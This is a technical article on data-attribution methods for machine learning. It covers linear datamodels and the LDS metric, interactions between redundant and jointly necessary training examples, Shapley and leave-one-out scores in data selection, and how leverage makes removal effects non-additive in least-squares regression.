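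Almost half the test images had a normalized residual, (B₂ + B₃ + …) divided by the average of f², below 0.1. The linear fit was best for images that the networks classified confidently, whether correctly or not, and much worse for images near the decision boundary. Quadratic and cubic fits gave similar estimates of the residual. Estimates based on ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 had a Spearman correlation of about 0.8, which the researchers took as a sign of remaining noise.

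The normalization makes these figures look more favourable to the LDS than they are, because the average of f² includes the squared mean, B₀. If an image's mean margin is three times its standard deviation across subsets, B₀ is nine times the variance, and the normalized residual can't exceed 0.1 even if all the variance comes from interactions and no additive predictor correlates with the output. The same effect may explain the result near the decision boundary. The mean margin is close to zero there, so the normalized residual is close to the true share of interactions in the variance, while B₀ makes it smaller for confidently classified images. The residual would therefore be larger near the boundary even if interactions had the same share of the variance for every image.

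About 44% of the images had a normalized noise stability above 0.9. Even at ρ = 0.2, this requires B₀ to be at least 87.5% of the average of f².

The experiment could still give the figure that matters for the LDS, because the algorithm estimates B₀ and B₁ separately. Dividing B₁ by h(1) − B₀ gives the additive share of the variance, and its square root is the correlation ceiling. The estimate would be less precise, because a small error relative to the average of f² can be large relative to the variance. Seed noise also biases the estimate, because squaring the average of ten runs adds a tenth of the seed variance to h(1), where it looks like an interaction. Multiplying the averages of two separate groups of runs on the same subset avoids this.

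*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) uses the same algorithm to check attribution scores. A company computes the scores and pays data owners in proportion, and an outsider who can do far fewer training runs wants to verify them. The company could halve every score to save money. The LDS would not change, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The squared error would rise, but to tell whether a given error results from cheating, the outsider needs to know the lowest error that a linear datamodel can achieve. That minimum is B₂ + B₃ + …, which the algorithm estimates.

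In Karchmer and colleagues' protocol, the company does most of the training. The outsider sends it a list of about 1/ε³ subsets, with the random seeds to use, and secretly retrains on about 1/ε² of them to check the returned models. If the checks pass, the outsider uses the company's models to estimate the lowest possible error and compares it with the scores' actual error on freshly drawn subsets. Karchmer and colleagues prove that the benchmark stays accurate to order ε even if about 1/ε returned outputs are false, few enough to escape the spot checks. The protocol reduces the outsider's share of the work but not the total number of models needed for the estimate, and the paper reports no experiments.

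### The effect of removing a group

Saunshi and colleagues also derive an exact expression for the average drop in output when one takes a random subset and deletes every member of a group I from it:

p·(sum of θᵢ over I) − sum over T ⊆ I with |T| ≥ 2 of (−1)^|T|·(p/(1 − p))^(|T|/2)·f̂_T.

The first part is the additive prediction. It has a factor of p because each member was in the subset only with probability p before the deletion. The second part comes from interactions within the group. Deleting a member sets its φᵢ to −√(p/(1 − p)), which produces the powers in the formula. Interactions that involve any example outside the group average to zero. For majority-of-three at p = 1/2, deleting all three examples gives 1.5 for the first part and −0.5 for the second, which add up to the true average drop of 1, from a mean of 0 to −1.

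The correction can be as large as √(B₂ + B₃ + …)/(1 − p)^(|I|/2), which grows exponentially with the size of the group. This is because a random subset lacks all of I with probability (1 − p)^|I|. The squared error averages B₂ + B₃ + … over all subsets, so its average over the subsets that lack all of I can be at most that amount divided by this probability. For a group of 20 examples at p = 1/2, the probability is about one in a million, so the typical error after removing the group could be about 1,000 times the typical error on random subsets.

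This exponential growth is a worst case. Saunshi and colleagues point out that in the removal experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the effect grew linearly or more slowly with group size. But they also construct a case where the growth is exponential, based on evidence that networks classify some unusual images correctly only after seeing enough closely related ones. In this case, the output is 1 if more than half of M related examples are in the training set and 0 otherwise, with p above 1/2.

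With M = 21 and p = 0.9, for instance, a typical training set contains about 19 of the related examples. A single example changes the output only if exactly ten of the other twenty are present, which has a probability of about 0.0000064. Removing any eleven makes the output 0. The group effect is therefore almost exactly 1, while the eleven single effects add up to about 0.00007, which is about 14,000 times smaller.

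Their general formula gives a minimum for this ratio of (2(1 − p))^(1 − k)/k for a group of k examples, which cannot be right for groups of this size. With k = 11, the minimum is about 890,000, which would require a group effect of about 63 on an output that never exceeds 1. The proof extrapolates linearly from very small groups and uses approximate binomial coefficients. The ratio still grows exponentially when the group is half of the related examples, but more slowly than the formula implies.

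The same case shows how much the measure of fit matters. At p = 0.9 the output is nearly always 1, so the best linear datamodel has a mean squared error of about 0.0000014. Yet the correlation ceiling is below 0.01, because almost none of the output's tiny variance is additive. At p = 1/2, 65% of the variance is additive and the ceiling is 0.81. A linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the training set would give each of the 21 examples a weight of about 0.18. It would therefore predict that removing five of them from the full set lowers the output by 0.88, but the actual drop is zero.

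### Probability and margin

The threshold example measures something like the probability of the correct label, which can't rise above 1. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the choice of the margin as the output may be one reason why Ilyas and colleagues saw nearly additive group effects. They replace the sharp threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that the probability is

1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u = α·(share of the related examples present − β).

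Here α sets how steep the curve is and β sets its midpoint. The margin is the log-ratio of the correct label's probability to the total probability of all other labels, which differs slightly from the usual definition. This margin is exactly u, which is linear in the number of related examples, so all coefficients of order two and higher are zero and group effects are additive.

With 20 related examples, α = 20 and β = 0.5, each example adds 1 to the margin. Removing one example from the full set lowers the probability by about 0.00008. Ten times that is 0.0008, but removing ten examples together lowers the probability from almost 1 to 0.5. On the margin scale, removing one example lowers the output by 1, and removing ten lowers it by 10.

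The argument shows that a logarithmic scale can remove interactions caused by saturation, but not that real margins are additive, because the example assumes that u is linear. If a correct prediction needed examples of two different kinds, u itself would contain an interaction, and taking logarithms would not remove it. The LDS can't help choose between the two scales, because the ranks are the same on both.

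### Weights that depend on the sampling fraction

The best linear weights can change with p, as they did in the four-example function. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, calculate this change for models trained on several tasks, where the units are whole tasks instead of single examples. They treat the inclusion of task i as a weight that can vary smoothly and expand the output to second order around the full training set. Let gᵢ be the first derivative with respect to that weight, which is what an influence function estimates, and let Hᵢⱼ be the second derivatives. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the fitted weight as approximately

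gᵢ − (1 − p)·(sum over all j of Hᵢⱼ) + ½(1 − 2p)·Hᵢᵢ.

The terms in Hᵢᵢ combine to −½Hᵢᵢ for any p, and gᵢ − ½Hᵢᵢ is the second-order approximation to the leave-one-out effect. The fitted weight is therefore roughly the leave-one-out effect minus (1 − p) times the sum of the task's interactions with all the other tasks. In the four-example function, this gives example 2 a weight of 0.5 + 1.5(1 − p), which equals its average effect of 2 − 1.5p.

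Part of the approximation's error comes from sampling a finite number of subsets. The rest is proportional to the size of the third derivatives and to K^1.5/p, where K is the number of tasks. The guarantee is therefore of little use for tens of thousands of separate examples unless the third derivatives are extremely small. When the second derivatives are also close to zero, fitted weights and influence functions should agree. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a nearly additive binary classification problem, where the correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.98 for the fitted weights and 0.97 for influence functions.

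Interactions add up in the weights, so many weak ones can shift the weights a lot without noticeably lowering the correlation. Suppose 100 related photographs have diminishing returns, with output m − m²/200 when m of them are in the training set. Each pair has an interaction of only −0.01. At p = 1/2, interactions account for about 0.5% of the variance and the correlation ceiling is above 0.99, so they would be almost undetectable from random halves. The fitted weight of each photograph is 0.5, but its leave-one-out effect from the full set is 0.005. The linear datamodel predicts that removing 20 photographs from the full set lowers the output by 10, but the actual drop is 2.

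Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that f could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. They expect a trained network to change little when its training set grows by 20%, and leave a mathematical explanation of this stability to future work. In the photograph example, the weights fall from 0.50 at p = 0.5 to 0.40 at p = 0.6. Because they all shrink by the same proportion, scores fitted at p = 0.5 would rank subsets just as well at p = 0.6, but would overstate every effect by about a quarter.

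## Duplicate and jointly necessary examples

A fitted weight averages an example's effect over many subsets, so it can be identical for examples that matter in opposite ways. Suppose the output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of two training examples and 0 otherwise, as might happen with two copies of a document that answers a question. The pair is redundant, and the output is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. If the output is instead 1 only when both examples are present, as when a question requires facts from two different documents, the pair is jointly necessary and the output is z₁z₂. The figures below for these and similar idealised outputs are calculations from the definitions, not published measurements.

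| Examples present | Redundant pair: output | Best linear prediction | Jointly necessary pair: output | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The predictions assume that each example is included independently with probability 1/2. In the redundant pair, adding example 1 raises the output by 1 if example 2 is absent and by 0 if it is present. In the jointly necessary pair, adding example 1 raises the output by 1 only if example 2 is present. Since example 2 is present half the time, the best weight is 1/2 for every example in both pairs. The linear part explains two-thirds of the variance in each pair, so the Pearson correlation is √(2/3), or 0.816. The rank correlation is also 0.816 if tied values share their average rank.

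Removing one example from the full set changes the output by 0 in the redundant pair and by 1 in the jointly necessary pair. The weights predict a change of 0.5 in both cases. They correctly predict the effect of removing both examples, but neither the scores nor their LDS distinguishes the two kinds of pair.

The two cases match because the jointly necessary pair's output on any subset is 1 minus the redundant pair's output on the complementary subset. At p = 1/2, a subset and its complement are equally likely, so replacing each output with 1 minus the output on the complementary subset keeps every first-order Fourier coefficient and reverses the sign of every pairwise one. Every output function therefore has a counterpart with the same best linear weights and opposite pairwise interactions.

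Exact leave-one-out scores distinguish the pairs, since they are 0 and 0 for the redundant pair and 1 and 1 for the jointly necessary pair. The redundant pair's scores correctly predict the effect of deleting either example alone, but they give every subset the same sum, so they cannot rank the subsets and the LDS is undefined.

### Groups of ten

If k examples are redundant, each one changes the output only when the other k − 1 are all absent, and if they are jointly necessary, only when the others are all present. Either event has probability 2^−(k−1) at p = 1/2, so this is each example's weight in the best linear fit. The output takes its less common value on one of the 2^k subsets, so its variance is 2^−k(1 − 2^−k). The linear part has variance k·2^−2k and therefore explains k/(2^k − 1) of the output's variance.

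| k | Weight of each example | Variance explained | Predicted effect of removing all k | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 43% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 16% | 0.31 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1% | 0.02 | 1 |

If the output depended only on ten such examples, the correlation could not exceed 0.1, and the low score would be a warning. But most outputs depend on other examples too. Suppose there are 1,000 others, each of which adds 0.1 to the output. These contribute 2.5 to the output's variance, while the ten redundant copies contribute less than 0.001. The best linear datamodel then misses only about 0.04% of the variance, so the correlation can reach 0.9998. Yet this datamodel predicts that removing all ten copies would lower the output by 0.02. The actual drop is 1, the same as from removing ten of the other examples.

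About one random subset in a thousand contains none of the ten copies, so a test with 100 subsets has about a 9% chance of including such a subset. Even then, it would hardly affect the overall ranking, because the error of 1 is smaller than the output's standard deviation of about 1.6 across subsets.

If the ten examples are instead jointly necessary, removing any one of them from the full set lowers the output by 1, ten times the effect of removing an ordinary example. But the fitted weight of each is about 50 times smaller than an ordinary example's. The ten examples whose individual removal matters most would therefore rank last, and the LDS would be the same.

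Each of the ten examples has a Shapley value of 0.1, whether they are redundant or jointly necessary, so the sum correctly predicts the effect of removing all ten. Over random subsets, the summed Shapley values have a correlation of about 0.995 with the output, slightly below that of the fitted weights. The fitted weights would therefore get a slightly higher LDS, even though they underestimate the group effect by a factor of 50. Shapley values can be wrong in other cases. For example, they predict a drop of 0.9 from removing nine of the ten copies, which changes nothing.

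### Telling the cases apart by changing p

At other values of p, redundant and jointly necessary examples have different weights. In a group of k, a redundant example has weight (1 − p)^(k−1) and a jointly necessary one has weight p^(k−1). For a pair at p = 0.9, these are 0.1 and 0.9. For a group of ten, they are one in a billion and 0.39. As p approaches 1, the weights approach the leave-one-out effects of 0 and 1. The weights of redundant examples fall as p rises and those of jointly necessary examples grow, so fitting linear datamodels at two sampling fractions could distinguish the cases.

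Heidari and colleagues describe this dependence with a curve for each example, gᵢ(t), which is the average effect of adding example i when each of the others is present with probability t. The curve's value at t = 1 is the leave-one-out effect, and its value at t = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value, which averages the effect equally over all subsets of the other examples. The Shapley value is the area under the curve from 0 to 1. This area is 1/k for each of k redundant examples and for each of k jointly necessary ones, so their Shapley values are the same in both cases.

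They also prove that gᵢ(t) is a polynomial in t whose coefficient on t^(j−1) is the sum of the coefficients of all order-j product terms that contain example i. If the curve is not flat, the example must therefore take part in an interaction, but a flat curve doesn't rule interactions out, because terms of the same order can cancel. For the output z₁z₂ − z₁z₃, the average effect of example 1 is p − p = 0 at every p, although adding it raises the output when only example 2 is present and lowers it when only example 3 is.

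### Questions that need several facts

Heidari and colleagues analyse larger combinations of these cases. They assume that a model answers a question correctly exactly when its training subset contains every group of data needed for the answer. These groups are the question's support. Their Theorem 1 shows that when such outcomes are summed over many questions with positive weights, the highest-order interaction involves as many groups as the largest support. Each question contributes one product term with a positive coefficient, so no two terms can cancel. If a question needs four facts from four separate groups, the sum contains a fourth-order interaction.

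The theorem gives the order of the interactions but not their share of the variance, which can be small when supports overlap. Suppose ten groups each contain one fact, and each of the 45 pairs of facts answers a different question. At p = 1/2, the additive share of the variance is two-thirds for any single question, as before. For average accuracy over all 45 questions, it is 18/19, and the correlation ceiling is 0.97. The additive share is higher because each group affects nine questions, so its first-order effects add up, while each pairwise interaction comes from only one question. A linear datamodel fitted to random halves would still predict that removing five groups from the full set lowers average accuracy by 0.5, but the actual drop is 0.78. The standard LDS treats each question as a separate query, so it would reveal more of the interaction than a correlation with average accuracy.

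Proposition 4 adds redundancy by letting several interchangeable groups supply each fact. For one question, the order of the interaction is then the total number of groups that supply any of the needed facts. With two facts and two sources for each, the output is

(z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄),

which is the earlier four-group example. Multiplying it out gives nine product terms, the largest containing all four groups. For one fact with ten sources there are 1,023 terms.

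A function with high-order interactions can still have a short description. Heidari and colleagues measure the description's length by CP rank, the smallest number of products that add up to the function, where each product has one factor per group. The function for ten jointly necessary groups has a CP rank of 1. The function for ten redundant groups has a CP rank of 2, because it equals 1 minus the product of all the (1 − zᵢ). The four-group example has a CP rank of 4.

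Another measure, tensor-train rank, depends on the order of the groups. At each point in the list, it is the number of values needed from the earlier groups to compute the output once the later groups are known. If the sources of each fact are next to each other, two values are always enough. If the four-group example is ordered 1, 3, 2, 4, the rank at the midpoint is 4 because both facts have one source on each side. These results motivate the low-rank datamodels that Heidari and colleagues fit to retrained models. They also show that additive scores can fail on functions with a simple structure. The exact ranks depend on the all-or-nothing assumption, which a trained model's log-likelihood may satisfy only roughly.

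Attribution scores alone do not reveal this structure, even when they are exact. The four-group example has the same Shapley values as the additive function |S|/4, where |S| is the number of groups in the subset.

Heidari and colleagues limit their claim about additive scores to scores computed once and reused for different subsets. Recomputing the scores after each removal can capture interactions. After example 1 is removed, the leave-one-out effect of example 2 rises from 0 to 1 if the pair is redundant and falls from 1 to 0 if the pair is jointly necessary. The successive effects add up to 1 in both cases, and exact leave-one-out effects recomputed this way always add up to the group effect. But each step requires training another model, and retraining once without the whole group would give the same total.

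### How duplicates divide credit

In *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026) study the use of such scores to select training data. They compare the performance of a model trained on the k highest-scoring examples with that of a model trained on the best possible set of k examples.

Their first result is negative even for outputs that never fall when data are added and that are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns. They use a nearest-neighbour classifier that is right about a location only if it has a training example there. The training set consists of clusters of duplicates, and the value of a subset is the total weight of the clusters with at least one example in it. If a cluster has m copies and weight M, each copy has a Shapley value of M/m, because it contributes only when it comes before the other copies in a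 random order. Its leave-one-out effect is 0 whenever m is at least 2.

Suppose a dataset has one cluster of ten copies with weight 1 and ten clusters of ten copies, each with weight 0.99. The ten highest Shapley values all belong to the first cluster, so selecting those examples gives a value of 1, whereas selecting one example from each of the ten best clusters would give 9.91. Leave-one-out effects are all zero, so a selection based on them is random. Patel and colleagues construct another case in which selecting ten examples by leave-one-out effect gives an expected value of at most 0.3, while the best possible value is 10. Sampling in proportion to Shapley values does not solve the problem either.

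*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same division of credit with a small neural network on a toy dataset. Only the point without a neighbour in its cluster has a non-zero leave-one-out effect, and Shapley values are smaller in larger clusters. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) calculate how many clusters are covered when all have the same size and weight. Every example then has the same score, so selecting by score is random, and ten examples drawn from ten large clusters cover 6.5 clusters on average. In their test, selecting by Shapley value covered 6.0 of ten clusters, while greedy selection, which adds one example at a time and accounts for those already chosen, covered 9.7.

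Additive scores can identify the best set. Patel and colleagues prove that any selection method that fixes its training experiments in advance can be written as a scoring method, by giving the chosen examples high scores and all others negative ones. Failures to find the best set come from using leave-one-out or average effects as the scores. A high LDS requires more than a good selection, since one list of scores has to rank all the sampled subsets.

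### Limited redundancy and broad coverage

Patel and colleagues offer two conditions that make these methods more reliable. The first limits redundancy through a quantity called curvature,

κ = 1 − the smallest value, over all i, of (leave-one-out effect of i)/(effect of adding i to the empty set).

If κ = 0, the output is additive. If κ = 1, at least one example that is useful alone becomes worthless when all the others are present. For outputs with diminishing returns, Patel and colleagues prove that the k examples with the highest leave-one-out effects achieve at least 1 − e^−(1−κ) of the best possible value. For the k examples with the highest Shapley values, the guaranteed fraction is 1 − e^−(1−κ)². At κ = 0.5, these guarantees are 39% and 22%.

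The bounds are loose. At κ = 0 the highest-scoring examples are the best set, but both formulas guarantee only 63% of its value. A shorter argument gives a bound of 1 − κ when examples are selected by leave-one-out effects. With diminishing returns, a set is worth at least the sum of its leave-one-out effects. The selected set has the largest such sum, which is at least 1 − κ times the value of the best set.

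Curvature also limits the error in predicted removals. If returns diminish and κ is below 1, the effect of removing any group from the full set is at least the sum of its leave-one-out effects and at most that sum divided by 1 − κ. At κ = 0.2, the sum underestimates the true effect by at most a fifth. This limit applies to deliberately chosen groups as well as random ones, which no LDS can guarantee. But κ depends on the worst example, so one exact duplicate pair in a training set of 50,000 makes κ equal to 1 and removes the limit, while barely changing the LDS.

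Joint necessity violates diminishing returns, so Patel and colleagues make coverage their second condition. In their example, a classifier learns a threshold at 0.5 on the interval from 0 to 1. With training points on only one side, it predicts the same label everywhere and is right half the time. The first point on the other side raises its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, even though that point alone would also have produced only a constant prediction. Once there are points on both sides, more points only refine the threshold. If m random points are always in the training set, the largest violation of diminishing returns is at most 4/m on average.

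They also measured violations for logistic regression on a tabular dataset and for a small network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. The largest violation they found shrank as the pool of training data grew. However, their theorem requires a fixed core in every subset, and they sampled random subsets from each pool instead. They also examined only a sample of cases, so they could have missed rare groups of jointly necessary examples, as the LDS can.

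Coverage is more useful for adding data than for attribution. If example 1 of a jointly necessary pair is always present, the output depends only on example 2, so it is additive. But a user may want to know what happens without example 1, and a random half of the training set leaves it out half the time.

### Deduplication and overlap in meaning

Patel and colleagues recommend deduplicating first, for instance by grouping examples whose internal representations in a model are similar, then scoring whole clusters. Another option is to score larger units such as data sources. Grouping works completely for exact copies. If ten copies form one unit, the output is 1 when a subset contains the unit and 0 when it doesn't, so the unit's weight is 1 at every p, and removing it lowers the output by 1. However, the score no longer describes the effect of removing a single copy.

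Paraphrases are harder to group than exact duplicates, because software that matches wording will miss them and grouping by meaning requires deciding which differences matter. That decision can depend on the query. Suppose document 1 contains fact A, document 2 contains facts A and B, and document 3 contains fact B. Documents 1 and 2 are redundant for a question about A, and documents 2 and 3 are redundant for a question about B. Merging documents 1 and 2 makes the output for A additive but leaves the merged unit and document 3 redundant for B. Merging all three makes both outputs additive but hides that document 1 is irrelevant to B. Using separate clusters for each question would avoid this, but testing them with an LDS would require retraining a separate set of models for each clustering.

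Clustering also depends on the representation. Bai and Zhi find that selecting data to cover the clusters fails when the model's representation does not express the groups that matter, as in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. On other image data, clusters found without labels accounted for between 46% and 74% of the variation in what the classifier had to predict. The rest was variation within clusters, between examples that a clustering step would treat as interchangeable. A text representation might also place a claim close to its denial, and merging the two would hide their large, opposing effects in a unit with almost no effect.

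Weak overlap can also survive deduplication. In the earlier case of 100 photographs with diminishing returns, each pair interacted too weakly to be marked as duplicates, and only grouping all 100 into one cluster would remove the combined effect. Similarity is also of little help in finding jointly necessary examples, because two facts that combine to answer a question may come from documents with nothing else in common.

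Patel and colleagues report no experiment on deduplication, and Bai and Zhi's evidence comes mainly from image classification, so it remains unclear how much redundancy clustering would leave among paraphrased documents. Retraining without each of two related clusters, and then without both, would test this. If removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, the clusters are still partly redundant.

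## Why removal effects do not add up in linear regression

Interactions also occur in ordinary least squares, which fits a linear function to numerical labels by minimising the sum of squared errors. Its training has no randomness, and an exact formula gives the effect of removing any group of training examples, so one can trace every departure from additivity to a particular term of the formula.

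Let training example i have a feature vector xᵢ with d entries and a label yᵢ, and let N be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training set. The fitted parameters are θ = N⁻¹(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ), and the output is the prediction xᵀθ for a query x. Let rᵢ = xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ be the fitted value at example i minus its label. In this section, the effect of a removal is the output after the removal minus the output before it.

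### Leverage

The leverage of example i is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀN⁻¹xᵢ.

The leverage of example i is how much its fitted value rises when its own label rises by 1. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d, so their average is d/n. Examples with unusual features have high leverage because few others constrain the fit near them. The cross-leverage hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀN⁻¹xⱼ is how much the fitted value at example i rises when the label of example j rises by 1. It can be negative, since raising a label at one end of a fitted line can lower the line at the other end.

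Let qᵢ = xᵀN⁻¹xᵢ be the corresponding quantity for the query and example i. The exact effect of removing example i is then

Aᵢ = qᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

An influence function gives only qᵢrᵢ, without dividing by 1 − hᵢ. A high-leverage example pulls the fit towards itself, so its error is small while it is in the training set. Dividing this error by 1 − hᵢ gives the error that a model trained without the example would make on it. At a leverage of 0.9, leaving out this factor understates the effect of removal tenfold. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers had nevertheless widely regarded influence functions as accurate for linear models.

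As an example, we fit a straight line with an intercept to six made-up points and use its prediction at x = 0 as the output. The fitted line is −0.83 + 1.4x.

| x | Label | Leverage | Influence estimate | Exact effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| 0 (two points) | 0 | 0.17 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

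The influence estimates rank the points correctly but understate the effects of the two outermost points by more than half.

The error matters most when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the same result for a class of regularised models that includes logistic regression. In these models, the influence estimate is approximately 1 − hᵢ times the true effect, where hᵢ is a generalised leverage. In simulated data with twice as many features as examples and weak regularisation, Kendall's rank correlation between influence estimates and true single effects was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of training examples were in the right order. Correcting the estimates for leverage raised the correlation to about 1.00. With strong regularisation, which lowers the leverages, both the corrected and uncorrected estimates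 ranked the examples perfectly. These experiments removed one example at a time, so none of the error came from adding effects.

### The exact effect of removing a group

For a group S, *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives the change in the parameters as

(N₋ₛ)⁻¹ · (sum of xᵢrᵢ over S),

where N₋ₛ is the matrix N recomputed from the retained examples. The sum in brackets is additive. All the interactions come from the matrix, because how far the fit moves in response to losing one example depends on which others are left to hold it in place. Influence functions use N instead of N₋ₛ.

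With a single parameter, the formula becomes an ordinary fraction:

Aₛ = (sum of qᵢrᵢ over S)/(1 − sum of hᵢ over S).

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes two ways for a set to be influential. Its members can pull the estimate in the same direction, which makes the numerator large, or they can supply much of the curvature, so that removing them makes the denominator small.

This also helps explain why sums can predict random subsets well. In a model that predicts the average label, every leverage is 1/n, and removing k examples changes the prediction by exactly (n − 1)/(n − k) times the sum of their individual effects. Removing half of a large dataset has almost twice the predicted effect, but the factor is the same for every group of k, so the LDS at a fixed subset size is 1. With more features, the factor varies between groups. But if there are many more examples than features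 and no small set of examples dominates, N₋ₛ is close to αN for nearly every random subset that keeps a share α of the data. Summed influence estimates are then too small by about the same factor for all these subsets, which does not affect the ranking. Removing a group chosen for its similar or unusual features can make N₋ₛ very different from αN.

Hu and colleagues write the group effect in a form that makes the interactions between the removed examples explicit. Their Proposition 3.2 is equivalent to

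Aₛ = qₛᵀ(I − G)⁻¹rₛ,

where qₛ and rₛ list the values of qᵢ and rᵢ for the k removed examples. The k × k matrix G has their leverages on the diagonal and their cross-leverages elsewhere. As long as the retained examples still determine all the parameters, one can expand the inverse as a series:

(I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + G³ + ….

Keeping only I in the series (I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + ⋯ gives the sum of the influence estimates. Hu and colleagues prove that each further term matches the next term of the Taylor expansion in the weight of the removed group, so stopping after G gives a second-order influence estimate. If the off-diagonal entries of G are set to zero, the exact inverse of I − G gives the sum of the leave-one-out effects. The influence estimate for a single point is therefore inaccurate because it ignores that point's leverage, and adding leave-one-out effects introduces error because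 it ignores the cross-leverage between points.

### Amplification and cancellation

For two examples, the formula is

Aᵢⱼ = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(Aᵢ + Aⱼ) + hᵢⱼ(qᵢrⱼ + qⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²].

If the cross-leverage hᵢⱼ is zero, this expression equals Aᵢ + Aⱼ. Otherwise, the hᵢⱼ² term shrinks the denominator, which inflates the result, and the numerator gains cross terms that can have either sign. Hu and colleagues use "amplification" for a group effect well above the sum of the single effects, and attribute it to the denominator. They use "cancellation" for a group whose removal has a smaller effect than removing only some of its members, and attribute it to the cross terms.

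The first attribution seems incomplete. Removing two identical examples, each with leverage 0.15, has 2.43 times the effect of removing one. The cross terms account for 0.36 of the 0.43 excess over the additive prediction of 2, and the denominator accounts for only 0.06. When cross-leverages are small, the cross terms generally matter more because they are proportional to hᵢⱼ, while the denominator changes only by hᵢⱼ².

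With c identical copies, each of leverage h, Hu and colleagues find that removing all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This ratio always exceeds c for two or more copies, and it grows without limit as ch, the combined leverage of the copies, approaches 1. For c = 5 and h = 0.15 it is 5 × 0.85/0.25 = 17, where additivity predicts 5.

A regression through the origin with five copies of one example at x = 3 and fifteen other examples at x = 1 has these leverages. Suppose each copy has label 6 and each of the others has label 1. The fitted slope is then 2 for the copies alone, 1 for the others alone, and 1.75 for all twenty.

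| Copies removed | Drop predicted by influence functions | Drop predicted by exact single effects | True drop in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.176 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.221 | 0.750 |

Influence functions understate the effect of removing all five copies by a factor of 4. Correcting the single effects multiplies the estimate by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, but adding the corrected effects still understates the total by a factor of 3.4. As with redundant documents, each copy appears unimportant because the others remain. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) likewise attributes the underestimation of groups of similar examples to the pairwise terms that additive estimates omit.

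The LDS does not detect the problem. Among subsets of a fixed size, both the slope and the summed scores rise with the number of copies included, so influence functions and exact single effects both have an LDS of exactly 1. This case is unusually favourable to a high LDS because it has only two kinds of training example.

The six-point dataset shows both amplification and cancellation. The points at −2 and 2 have the largest positive single effects, 0.91 and 0.37, which add up to 1.28. Their cross-leverage is −0.23, and removing both raises the prediction by only 0.83, less than removing the point at −2 alone. With the point at −2 in the training set, its low label tilts the line above the point at 2, so removing the point at 2 raises the prediction. Once the point at −2 is gone, the line passes below the point at 2, so removing that point lowers the prediction.

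The points at 1 and 2 have a cross-leverage of 0.37, and both lie below the original line. Their single effects add up to 0.50, but removing both raises the output by 1.38, because no point to the right of zero remains to keep the line down. This pair is the most influential of the fifteen, but adding single effects ranks it fifth and ranks the pair at −2 and 2 first. The LDS for subsets of four examples, which is the rank correlation between predicted and true effects across all fifteen pairs, is still 0.94.

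### When ranking by single effects picks the wrong set

Hu and colleagues prove that such failures can arise in a broad class of regression datasets. In their setting, all labels lie on a linear function of the features except those of examples 1 and n, which are off by ε and pε. The query is (x₁ + p·xₙ)/(1 + p), a weighted combination of these two examples. For this query, no other example has a positive single effect, so only examples 1 and n matter for the ranking. The theorems also assume that the other examples determine all the parameters.

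- Theorem 3.1 concerns influence functions and the single most influential example. If example 1 has higher leverage than example n, there is a value of p for which influence functions rank n first although removing example 1 has the larger effect.
- Theorem 3.5 concerns exact single effects and amplification. If there are c copies of each exceptional example, with c at least 2, and example 1 has the higher leverage, there is a value of p for which the ranking fails to find the most influential set of at most c examples.
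- Theorem 3.6 concerns exact single effects and cancellation. If the cross-leverage between the exceptional examples is not zero, however small, there is a value of p for which the ranking fails to find the most influential set of at most two examples.

The proof of Theorem 3.5 shows that ranking by single effects can fail over a wide range. With five copies of each example, and leverages of 0.15 for each copy of example 1 and 0.05 for each copy of example n, removing all five copies has 17 times the effect of removing one for example 1, and 6.3 times for example n. The copies of example n therefore have the larger single effect but the smaller group effect when the ratio of their single effect to that of example 1 is between 1 and 2.7. If all cross-leverages are zero, exact single effects add up and the ranking always finds the best set.

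These are existence results, so they do not show how often the ranking fails on ordinary data. The value of p sets both the labels and the query, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their negative results depend critically on the choice of query. They argue that the failures persist for a range of nearby queries because the effects vary continuously with the query. When the cross-leverage is positive, the proof of Theorem 3.6 uses a negative p, so the query lies on the line through the two exceptional examples but not between them, which is a kind of extrapolation. The six-point dataset is also constructed, but its query is the centre of the data, so the failure does not require an unusual query.

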